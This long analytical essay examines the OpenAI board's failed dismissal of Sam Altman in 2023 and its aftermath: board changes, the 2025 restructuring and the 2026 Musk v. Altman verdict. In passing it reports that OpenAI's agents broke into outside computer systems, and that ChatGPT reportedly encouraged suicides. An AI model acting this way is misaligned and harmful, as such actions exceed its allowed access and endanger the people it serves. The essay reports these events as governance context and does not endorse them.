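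The directors had good reason to fear a leak. Toner has said that if Altman had had "any inkling" of their plans, he would have done everything he could to undermine the board before it acted. He had already tried to change its membership. In April 2023 he emailed the directors suggesting that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, according to Toner's deposition, excerpted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the board had recently agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own competing models would disqualify a director, and Quora was not training any. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively. Six months later, Altman was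 trying to remove Toner.

The four directors had less reason to hurry because, as long as they agreed, they were a majority of six, and the other two could not add or remove a director without at least one of their votes. The danger was that one of the four would change position, as Sutskever did three days after the announcement. A few more weeks of planning might have revealed his doubts while the directors could still drop the idea quietly.

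### Silence about the reasons

The directors told almost nobody about their plan before the vote because they feared what Altman would do. That reason for secrecy ended at noon on Friday, when they told him of their decision.

Their other reason lasted longer. Reece (2025) quotes a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, according to which the directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had given them some of the most detailed evidence. This was a decent motive, since Murati had to run the company and would be working for Altman again if he came back. Public accusations of lying can also lead to a lawsuit.

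But most of the case against Altman did not depend on Murati. In McCauley's deposition, also excerpted by Heath, a lawyer took her through six incidents and she confirmed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
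- He had not told them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had claimed, falsely in McCauley's view, that she thought Toner should obviously leave.
- He had said that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review.

Only the last of these is known to have rested on Murati's screenshots. The directors knew first-hand about the arguments over the safety expert, the release of ChatGPT and the dispute over Toner. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises Hagey's reporting, says that Toner found out for herself that the safety board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements. The directors could therefore have included several specific charges in their first statement without exposing anyone.

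Three of the six incidents concerned safety reviews, so a fuller statement would also have told the public much earlier that safety was part of the dispute. But publishing one of those three would have embarrassed Microsoft, the company whose patience the directors most needed. According to the same summary, Microsoft had run the test in India without approval from the safety board, in which it was a partner.

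On Sunday the directors issued a second statement, which Field quotes. They said that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company and that dismissing him was the only way to defend the mission, but they still gave no example. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this".

The directors told the executives little more than they told the public. At one meeting, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit otherwise. Even a short list of incidents, given to the executives in confidence on Friday afternoon, would have been better than nothing. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* finds some irony in Toner and McCauley's later complaint that OpenAI released few specifics from the WilmerHale review.

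### Murati, Microsoft and the missing successor

The directors' worst mistake was to build the plan around Murati without first asking whether she would support it. According to the passage Reece quotes, they had counted on her to calm employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive. She learned of this role the evening before the announcement.

By Toner's account, Murati was willing to serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati did not see that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself", so the board and Murati were each waiting for the other to do it. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent. Her complaint seems fair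 because, although she had supplied much of the evidence, she had not chosen what the directors would do with it.

The directors could have asked Mira Murati a week earlier whether she would defend the dismissal in front of the staff. She might have warned Altman, since she had taken her criticisms directly to him the year before. But the risk was worth taking, because if she had said no, the directors would have learned before the decision was public that they had no manager to carry it out.

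The case for giving Microsoft more notice is weaker. The board had no duty to consult its investors, as MacLellan points out, though failing to get their support did not help it. Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre at UC Law San Francisco, told her that the surprise of Microsoft's chief executive and the big investment firms showed how little governance OpenAI had. A day's notice would have let the directors assure Nadella that the contract, the models and the management team would stay the same. He says he wanted continuity above all, so he might have listened.

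He might also have phoned Altman. He was offering Altman ideas by the next morning, before the staff had made any threats. He seems unlikely to have accepted four directors' word about a man he had worked with for years unless someone he trusted inside OpenAI agreed with them. That person would have been Murati, so this problem was largely the same as the last one.

Boards commonly name an interim chief executive, and a secret search for a permanent one would have been difficult because candidates would have had to consider a job that was not vacant without asking anyone at the company about it. But losing their interim within two days hurt the directors. In the early hours of Monday, Murati described her replacement to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and the staff letter complained that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". The directors would have done better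 to name someone on Friday who wanted the dismissal to succeed, even if the staff knew that person less well.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

While looking for someone to run OpenAI, the directors briefly discussed a merger with its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever dated the contact to Saturday 18 November, or Sunday at the latest. In his account, Toner told the other directors on a call that a merger had been proposed. The Information noted that this could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left in 2020. Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement on a call that followed, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive".

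Toner disputed this publicly as soon as the deposition came out. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," she wrote in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. She also disagreed with his recollection of what the other directors had thought. According to the institute's summary, Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first.

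Sutskever and Toner agree that a call took place but disagree about who arranged it and who liked the idea. Sutskever testified under oath, but he was recalling a hectic weekend two years later and hedged most of his answers. Toner denied his account in an unsworn post. She had an obvious interest in denying it, but she should know whether she set up the call. Thezvi finds her denial highly credible. Nobody has published a message or call record that would settle the disagreement.

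The merger talks with Anthropic bear on the charge that the dismissal was a factional plot. Anthropic's founders had personal ties to Open Philanthropy, and two of the four directors had EA ties. If those directors had removed Altman to hand OpenAI to friends at Anthropic, one would expect a merger proposal within a day or two.

The directors' other actions that weekend do not suggest that they had planned a merger with Anthropic. People planning a merger usually find out beforehand whether it is possible, and this one failed almost as soon as anyone discussed it. The directors had already named Murati and announced a search, and when the talks failed they hired Shear, who had no connection with Anthropic. The plan would also have needed Sutskever's vote, and he hated the idea.

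A more ordinary explanation is that the directors urgently needed someone who could run a large AI laboratory, and very few such people existed. OpenAI's Charter may also have made turning to a competitor seem less strange to them. In a clause that INSEAD Knowledge quotes, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The clause did not apply to Anthropic in November 2023, because Anthropic was not in that position, but directors who took the Charter seriously would not have seen a competitor only as an enemy.

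Even so, it was a bad idea. The staff were unlikely to welcome the head of a competitor as Altman's replacement. Even considering the idea gave OpenAI's lawyers material for the theory of a plot, and Sarah Eddy was still asking about it in 2025.

### Could a different plan have worked?

Better choices would have improved the directors' chances. The directors might still have been more likely to lose than to win, depending on how the staff, the investors and Microsoft would have reacted to a plan without these mistakes.

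If the directors had published their evidence on Friday, employees would have seen six specific incidents and might at least have waited before signing the staff letter, which was mainly a complaint about process. Delay would have helped the directors a good deal, because each employee's decision to leave depended on how many others seemed likely to go.

However, several people who knew the evidence still chose Altman. Murati knew more of it than anyone. In the early hours of Monday she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and she still hoped that Nadella would undo their decision. She testified that the problems with Altman continued after he came back. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* adds that Taylor, Summers and probably the three directors who joined in March 2024 had read WilmerHale's findings and still thought Altman should run the company.

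That last point is weaker than it looks. By March 2024 everyone knew what had happened to the previous board, and a director could believe every charge and still not want to try removing Altman again. Murati's choice is better evidence, although she too made it when the company already seemed about to collapse. People who heard the same charges on Friday, while the company was still calm, might have weighed them differently. Publishing the charges would probably have improved the directors' chances but not been enough by itself, since most of the incidents look small individually and Altman had an innocent explanation for several of them.

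The directors might have kept the tender offer out of the dispute by acting before the sale was planned, or by waiting a month or two until it closed. Waiting looks better, because employees would have received some cash and Thrive would no longer have had a pending purchase that everyone connected with Altman's return. Acting earlier would have been less likely to avoid the problem, since OpenAI held such sales more than once. Brockman was already discussing who might take part in one in October 2022.

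But the tender offer was a small part of the money at stake. Heath reports that the $25 billion estimate for matching the employees' equity left out Sutskever's vested shares, and that including them raised it to $29 billion. Even if every dollar of Thrive's $1 billion purchase had gone to employees, it would have covered about 4 per cent of the $25 billion. Better timing would have removed one grievance, but the other 96 per cent would still have depended on the company's survival, and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive.

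Acting earlier, when the board was larger, would have changed more. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so the four would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. A dismissal with Hoffman's support would have been much harder to portray as the work of amateurs. Altman had credited Hoffman with helping to get the first Microsoft deal done, so Microsoft would have had a director it knew to call. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 company boards, told MacLellan that companies do better with larger boards of mixed experience, partly because such boards know how to deal with big partners and employees.

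But the directors probably did not have the five votes in January 2023. Sutskever testified that removal "was not feasible" until the departures, because most of the directors were friendly with Altman. Zilis had been upset about ChatGPT, but after the dismissal she texted Altman that she cared about him. Altman wanted Hurd back on the board after Hurd's presidential campaign, and proposed giving the campaign several hundred thousand dollars until McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner objected. There was also less evidence in January, because the disputes over D'Angelo's seat, GPT-4 Turbo and Toner's paper all came later. If the directors had raised the matter then, most likely nothing would have happened, or Altman would have promised to keep the board better informed. Either might still have been better for them than what did happen.

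The three directors might have won better terms by holding out a few more days in November, because the other side was also short of time. Holding out to the end would have risked leaving the charity with a company that had no staff. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, and Musk's company. Altman and Microsoft would also have lost any researcher who went to either one. A few hours earlier, Altman had told Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He may not have meant it, and she did not take him up on it.

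The directors were under personal pressure as well. Fortune reported that Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. With more experience, or lawyers they trusted more, the three might have kept a second board seat. But a few extra days seem unlikely to have made the dismissal permanent, since more than 95 per cent of the staff already opposed it.

The most promising alternative was a more modest step: the four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board but kept Altman as chief executive. The 2016 bylaws required only their four signatures for this, and they would not have needed to find a new chief executive. They could then have ordered an outside inquiry, required regular reports on safety reviews, and ended the deadlock over new members. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had considered at least four AI safety experts for the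 board, including Paul Christiano, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds.

This would not have cured the distrust. Altman would still have controlled most of what the directors heard, and he would have known that they were investigating him. He might have resigned in protest and taken the staff with him. But employees would have had much less to be angry about, Microsoft would have had no unemployed chief executive to hire, and Altman would have had to start the crisis himself over the loss of a seat on a nonprofit board. He accepted that loss in the settlement and worked without the seat for more than three months, which shows that he and the company could function that way. However, he was getting his job back in exchange, so the settlement does not prove that he would have accepted the loss otherwise.

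A structural limit may therefore have applied to only some decisions. Once Microsoft was willing to match the employees' equity, the directors could hardly have kept Altman out if the staff were determined to bring him back. Their only real chance of making the dismissal last was to keep the staff from turning against it, which required Murati's open support and a specific explanation on the first day. That chance was probably less than even. The directors never tried to impose a smaller constraint, which would have been more likely to succeed.

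### How much one reversal can tell

The reversal alone is not strong evidence that such boards are powerless or that this one was incompetent, as a worked example with invented probabilities shows. Many people have nonetheless drawn a more confident conclusion from the crisis, usually one of these two.

Someone might start out thinking the two explanations equally likely. If there was a structural limit, the probability that the company would reverse the dismissal was, say, 90 per cent. If there was no such limit and the directors simply executed badly, it was still perhaps 60 per cent, because boards that make this many mistakes often lose.

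Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

(50 : 50) × (90 : 60) = 60 : 40

The reversal moves this person from even odds to 60:40 in favour of a structural limit. Someone who began at 20 per cent would move only to 27 per cent. These shifts are small because the reversal was likely under both explanations. It would take six independent cases of the same kind to move a person from even odds past 90 per cent.

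The result depends on the estimate of a 60 per cent chance that a board with real power would still have lost after making these mistakes. A reader who thinks such a board would usually have survived them might put that chance at 30 per cent, which would make the probability of a structural limit 75 per cent. But the directors' blunders were serious enough to make 30 per cent look low. The worse one thinks their execution was, the less one can infer from their defeat about what a competent board could have done.

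A well-run attempt would provide far better evidence of whether a structural limit exists. Suppose another board, with similar legal powers and staff who could leave about as easily, dismisses its chief executive after holding an inquiry, has a successor willing to take over, and publishes an explanation. Suppose also that the dismissal has a 20 per cent chance of lasting if there is a structural limit and a 70 per cent chance if there is not. The table gives the probability of a structural limit at each stage, again using invented numbers.

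| Before November 2023 | After the reversal at OpenAI | If a well-run dismissal then fails | If a well-run dismissal then lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 63% |

Such a case may not come along soon, since few AI companies have boards of this kind and their directors all know what happened at OpenAI. In the meantime, a poorly executed dismissal that was not reversed, at a company whose staff could leave as easily as OpenAI's, would be strong evidence against a structural limit. So would a case in which a chief executive gave way when outside directors imposed a smaller measure, such as a delayed release or an inquiry.

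OpenAI's own records could also narrow the question by showing how many employees signed the staff letter before they heard about Microsoft's offer. If several hundred did, the directors had lost the staff through their own conduct. If most signed afterward, Microsoft's money probably mattered more than anything the directors had said or failed to say.

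## Whether the failed dismissal strengthened commercial control

Three years after the dismissal, Altman still runs OpenAI and is back on its board, and the company has removed the limit on what its investors can earn. Of the four directors who voted against him, only D'Angelo remains. But OpenAI was becoming more commercial before the directors acted, and some of these changes would have come anyway, so they are not enough to conclude that the directors destroyed the oversight they were trying to defend.

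### What would count as backfire

Commercial control here means the power of OpenAI's managers, employees and investors to get their way when their interests conflict with the charity's mission. The dismissal backfired if it left commercial control stronger than it would otherwise have been, and merely failed if it had no effect on that control.

Comparing OpenAI before and after the failed dismissal cannot show whether the attempt strengthened or weakened commercial control. Suppose someone could score commercial control from 0 to 100, and the score rose from 60 in November 2023 to 80 three years later. If OpenAI's need for money alone would have raised the score to 70, the attempt backfired and added 10 points. If the score would have reached 90 without the attempt, the same rise to 80 means the attempt held it down by 10.

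Nobody can know how OpenAI would have developed if the four directors had not acted, but its board would still have been unsettled. Three seats were empty, and Altman was looking into removing Toner, which Sutskever had once supported. Under the 2016 bylaws, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman would have needed one more signature to remove her. So it would be wrong to compare the OpenAI of 2026 with one in which Toner and McCauley served undisturbed for three more years.

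### The board since the crisis

Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were the only directors for less than four months. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), OpenAI wanted Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman for their experience of "navigating complex regulatory environments".

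Rosie Campbell, the safety employee who had signed the staff letter, told the jury in May 2026 that this change of directors had worried her. She thought the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors, The Mendocino Voice reported. She was right about the early appointments, because Toner had worked on AI policy for years and none of the five people who joined between November 2023 and March 2024 came from that field.

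OpenAI has since filled part of the gap with Zico Kolter, who studies AI safety and runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Simo left the board to become a senior OpenAI executive. Summers was still a director in October 2025, but OpenAI no longer lists him as one.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two chief executives from banking, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to its board. Christiano joined in September, bringing the board to eleven directors, nine of whom also vote on the commercial company's board.

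| Director | Background | Joined | Vote on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Before the crisis | Yes |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce, now runs the AI startup Sierra | November 2023 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned March 2024 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Yes |
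| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | AI safety researcher | August 2024 | No |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Yes |
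| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | No |

The two safety researchers are the charity's only directors without a vote on the company's board, whose meetings they attend as observers. This protects them from having to serve shareholders as well as the charity, but it also keeps them out of that board's ordinary decisions.

Christiano is the only one of the eleven directors with a documented tie to EA, compared with two of six in November 2023. He is an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI because, when he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level", meaning the risk of losing control of AI. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes the post.

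The old directors had wanted someone like him, and OpenAI had considered him before the dismissal. But he was appointed almost three years after the dismissal, once OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI had also agreed with Delaware to have a second director who served only the Foundation, and that deadline was seven weeks away. The break-ins and the deadline explain his appointment better than anything the old board did.

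### The safety teams and the exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI closed two teams that had worked on the dangers of more advanced AI. The Superalignment team was studying how to keep superhuman AI under human control, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power and that the company had been giving products priority over safety.

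Campbell worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and was particularly worried that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI closed the team in the autumn and let its members look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the same work, and she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work, according to The Mendocino Voice.

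Sutskever, a founder with a seat on the board, had led the Superalignment team. He lost the seat because of the dismissal and left the company within six months. Without the dismissal he might have stayed, and the team would have been harder to close. Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, though, and OpenAI still employs many people on safety. The dismissal has a weaker connection with the end of AGI Readiness, which came almost a year later. Campbell described a gradual shift from research to commercial products over her years at the company.

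In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Equity was a large part of their pay, so this gave OpenAI considerable power over the people best placed to criticise it. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Twelve former employees later filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and one of them accused Altman of lying about how much he had known.

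These terms predated the crisis, although they are sometimes cited as a sign of what OpenAI became after Altman's return. OpenAI dropped them six months after the crisis, which slightly weakened commercial control. The twelve former employees would have taken a much greater financial risk in filing their brief if the terms had still applied.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake and run charitable programmes in fields such as health care and education.

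The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could stop this plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. After "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

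Microsoft could also have blocked the change. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that day that Microsoft agreed in return for a stake worth $135 billion and new contract terms. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

When the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

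Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest advocates, had opposed the original plan. The table draws on the comparison in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
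| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | The choice of company directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the promise to assist a safer project that is close to AGI survive? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Perhaps 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

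Not For Private Gain called the result a "significant downgrade" from the old structure but a substantial improvement on the proposal. That seems right, since the nonprofit has less power on paper than in November 2023 but much more than OpenAI's leaders first wanted to leave it.

### How much control the Foundation kept

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, through a special class of shares. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that carry a vote on directors, with some exceptions.

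However, shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025 they owned 74 per cent of the shares. If every share carries one vote, removal was unlikely, because the holders of about nine tenths of those shares would have had to support it. They would also have needed Microsoft, since the others together held only 47 per cent. New share issues could make removal easier by shrinking the Foundation's percentage.

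The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, whose members include Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Christiano, can order the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The old board had wider powers but no such committee. Some of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far that authority extends.

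Both attorneys general attached conditions to their agreement not to object. The most important for oversight are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' money.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
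- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in its own rights. The state can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

The last condition is the easiest to meet without changing anything. OpenAI counts Taylor, Ogunlesi and D'Angelo as independent, although Obsolete pointed out that all three run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work.

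A harder problem is that the Foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. Suppose the committee orders OpenAI to hold back a model that the company's managers want to release. A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval, and the company's directors must decide based on the mission alone. If the directors allow the release anyway, the Foundation can replace them, but this takes the votes of six of its own eleven directors. Only two of the eleven, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the company's board, so at least four directors would have to vote to replace a board they belong to.

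The attorneys general foresaw some of this. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year, which Christiano's appointment achieved. Under California's version, one "current" director, in addition to Kolter, will serve only the Foundation. Read literally, this required someone already a director in October 2025 to give up a vote on the company's board, and the 2026 announcements of new directors mention no such move. If "current" means current at the deadline, Christiano satisfies California's requirement too.

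The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen considers the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The old directors tried once, in November 2023, and failed. The main addition since then is oversight by the state officials, who can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission, and employees cannot reverse a court order by threatening to leave for Microsoft.

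### What the nonprofit gave up

David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that the charity gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return, both in the 2023 deal in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and in the 2025 restructuring. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for OpenAI, answered that the Foundation's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more.

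Each side has a point, because the old arrangement paid the nonprofit little unless OpenAI earned an enormous amount. OpenAI has not disclosed the full caps, so these numbers are invented. Suppose everyone's capped claims added up to $2 trillion, and the nonprofit was entitled to 2 per cent of that and everything beyond it. If OpenAI earned $1 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion with a 26 per cent stake, not counting the warrant. If OpenAI earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $8 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new. The old terms would pay the nonprofit more if OpenAI's lifetime earnings exceeded a little over $2.6 trillion.

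The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the investors' caps in exchange for a larger share of ordinary profits. That trade would be sensible for most charities, but OpenAI had created the caps for the case in which one company's AI produces much of the world's wealth, and in that case the public is worse off under the new terms.

Jackson's question also implied that grants could achieve the mission. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed huge computing power for its commercial products but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A Foundation with $200 billion can pay for a great deal of research and medicine, but the old directors were trying to preserve the ability to tell the company to stop.

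The warrant may make that harder. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that rewarding the Foundation for a tenfold rise in the share price gives it a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake would give it some interest in growth anyway.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026).

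Her remark concerned the timing of the lawsuit. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict leaves open whether the company betrayed its mission. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

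The finding is slightly relevant to whether the dismissal backfired. Musk had three years to sue and did so in 2024, so the jurors must have thought he knew, or should have known, of his grounds for complaint by 2021. They did not necessarily think his complaint was justified. But if OpenAI did abandon its mission in the way Musk alleged, the signs were visible at least two years before the directors dismissed Altman.

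OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing the following month. In September Altman said it would not list in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Delaying a listing for safety would be some evidence against commercial control, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. According to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), investors had shown less interest than OpenAI expected, and the company cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and its valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

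### Did the dismissal cause the restructuring?

The dismissal and Altman's return "kicked off the company's effort to restructure", according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. This is plausible because investors learned in November 2023 that a few directors they couldn't vote out were able to remove the chief executive without warning, and nearly destroy the company in the process. That gave them good reason to want different terms before investing more.

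OpenAI's own argument to regulators fits this. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI defended the restructuring to Bonta in reply to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. According to Obsolete, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors in its recent funding rounds had declined because of its nonprofit governance. OpenAI had every reason to stress this because it wanted Bonta's approval, but the claim is probably true of some investors. It does not show how many of them were thinking of the dismissal, since an investor could dislike a charity's control or a cap on profits without knowing about it.

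Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, has argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money, so the purpose of the change must be to escape the duty to humanity. If he is right about the cap, fear of the board becomes a more likely motive, which would support the view that the dismissal backfired. But the 100-fold cap applied to the first investors, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected lower caps for later rounds. A lower cap would matter more to investors buying into a company already worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

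OpenAI would have faced strong pressure to restructure even if the directors had not dismissed Altman. It had relied on investors to pay for computing power since 2019, and its employees already had a large stake in its commercial success. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were directors when OpenAI made the 2023 Microsoft deal that Schizer criticised. By late 2025, OpenAI expected its spending through 2029 to exceed its revenue by $115 billion. Few investors would supply that much money on the terms of a donation, whoever was on the board.

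The dismissal therefore probably hastened the restructuring but was not necessary for it. It may also have shaped the first proposal, which would have removed all of the nonprofit's power over the business. If the only aim had been to raise money, OpenAI could have proposed abolishing the caps and leaving the nonprofit in control, which is roughly the arrangement it eventually adopted.

### Did the crisis help to save the nonprofit's control?

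Publicity from the crisis may have worked against commercial control. Before November 2023, few people outside the industry knew that a charity controlled OpenAI. Afterwards this was one of the best-known facts about the company, which must have made it easier for former employees, nonprofits and labour leaders to interest the public in a dispute about corporate structure. Musk first sued OpenAI three months after Altman's return.

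There is little direct evidence that the failed dismissal influenced the attorneys general. Jennings's office attributed her review to the news of OpenAI's plan, and supervising charities was already part of her job. Both officials also had newer reasons to be strict. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, calling the deaths "unacceptable". They might well have demanded the same conditions if the board had not dismissed Altman.

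OpenAI's managers had their own reason to keep some nonprofit control. In February 2025 the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk, according to a Financial Times report that Not For Private Gain cites. A charity that alone appoints the company's directors can protect managers from hostile shareholders, provided the charity's own directors are friendly to the managers. The Foundation's legal power would then restrain investors more than it restrained Altman. The nonprofit's continued legal control is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that the failed dismissal strengthened commercial control, and how much it counts depends heavily on who the directors are.

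### The directors' seats and the lost threat

The dismissal did its clearest damage on the board, where Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats as a result. If they had not acted, Altman might have found the fourth signature he needed to remove Toner, but there is no sign that McCauley or Sutskever was about to leave. Even without Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo would have outnumbered Altman and Brockman three to two until new directors joined.

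Those votes would have mattered a lot in 2024, when OpenAI drew up its plan to end the charity's control. The old directors could have refused to approve it, or demanded conditions, before any attorney general became involved. The board that replaced them approved the final terms unanimously. The old directors might also have given in to pressure from investors and from employees whose shares depended on new investment. But refusing to approve the plan would have been much easier to defend than suddenly dismissing a popular chief executive.

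The board also lost much of its ability to threaten Altman with dismissal. Such a threat restrains a chief executive only while people believe the board can carry it out, and the failed dismissal in November 2023 showed publicly that it could not. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thought the new directors were pressing the company harder for investor returns.

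The failed attempt only partly explains why the threat of dismissal is weak today. OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion, more than fourteen times its valuation in the 2023 tender offer. Employees and investors now have far more to lose from a crisis, and they would strongly resist a dismissal even if nobody had tried one before.

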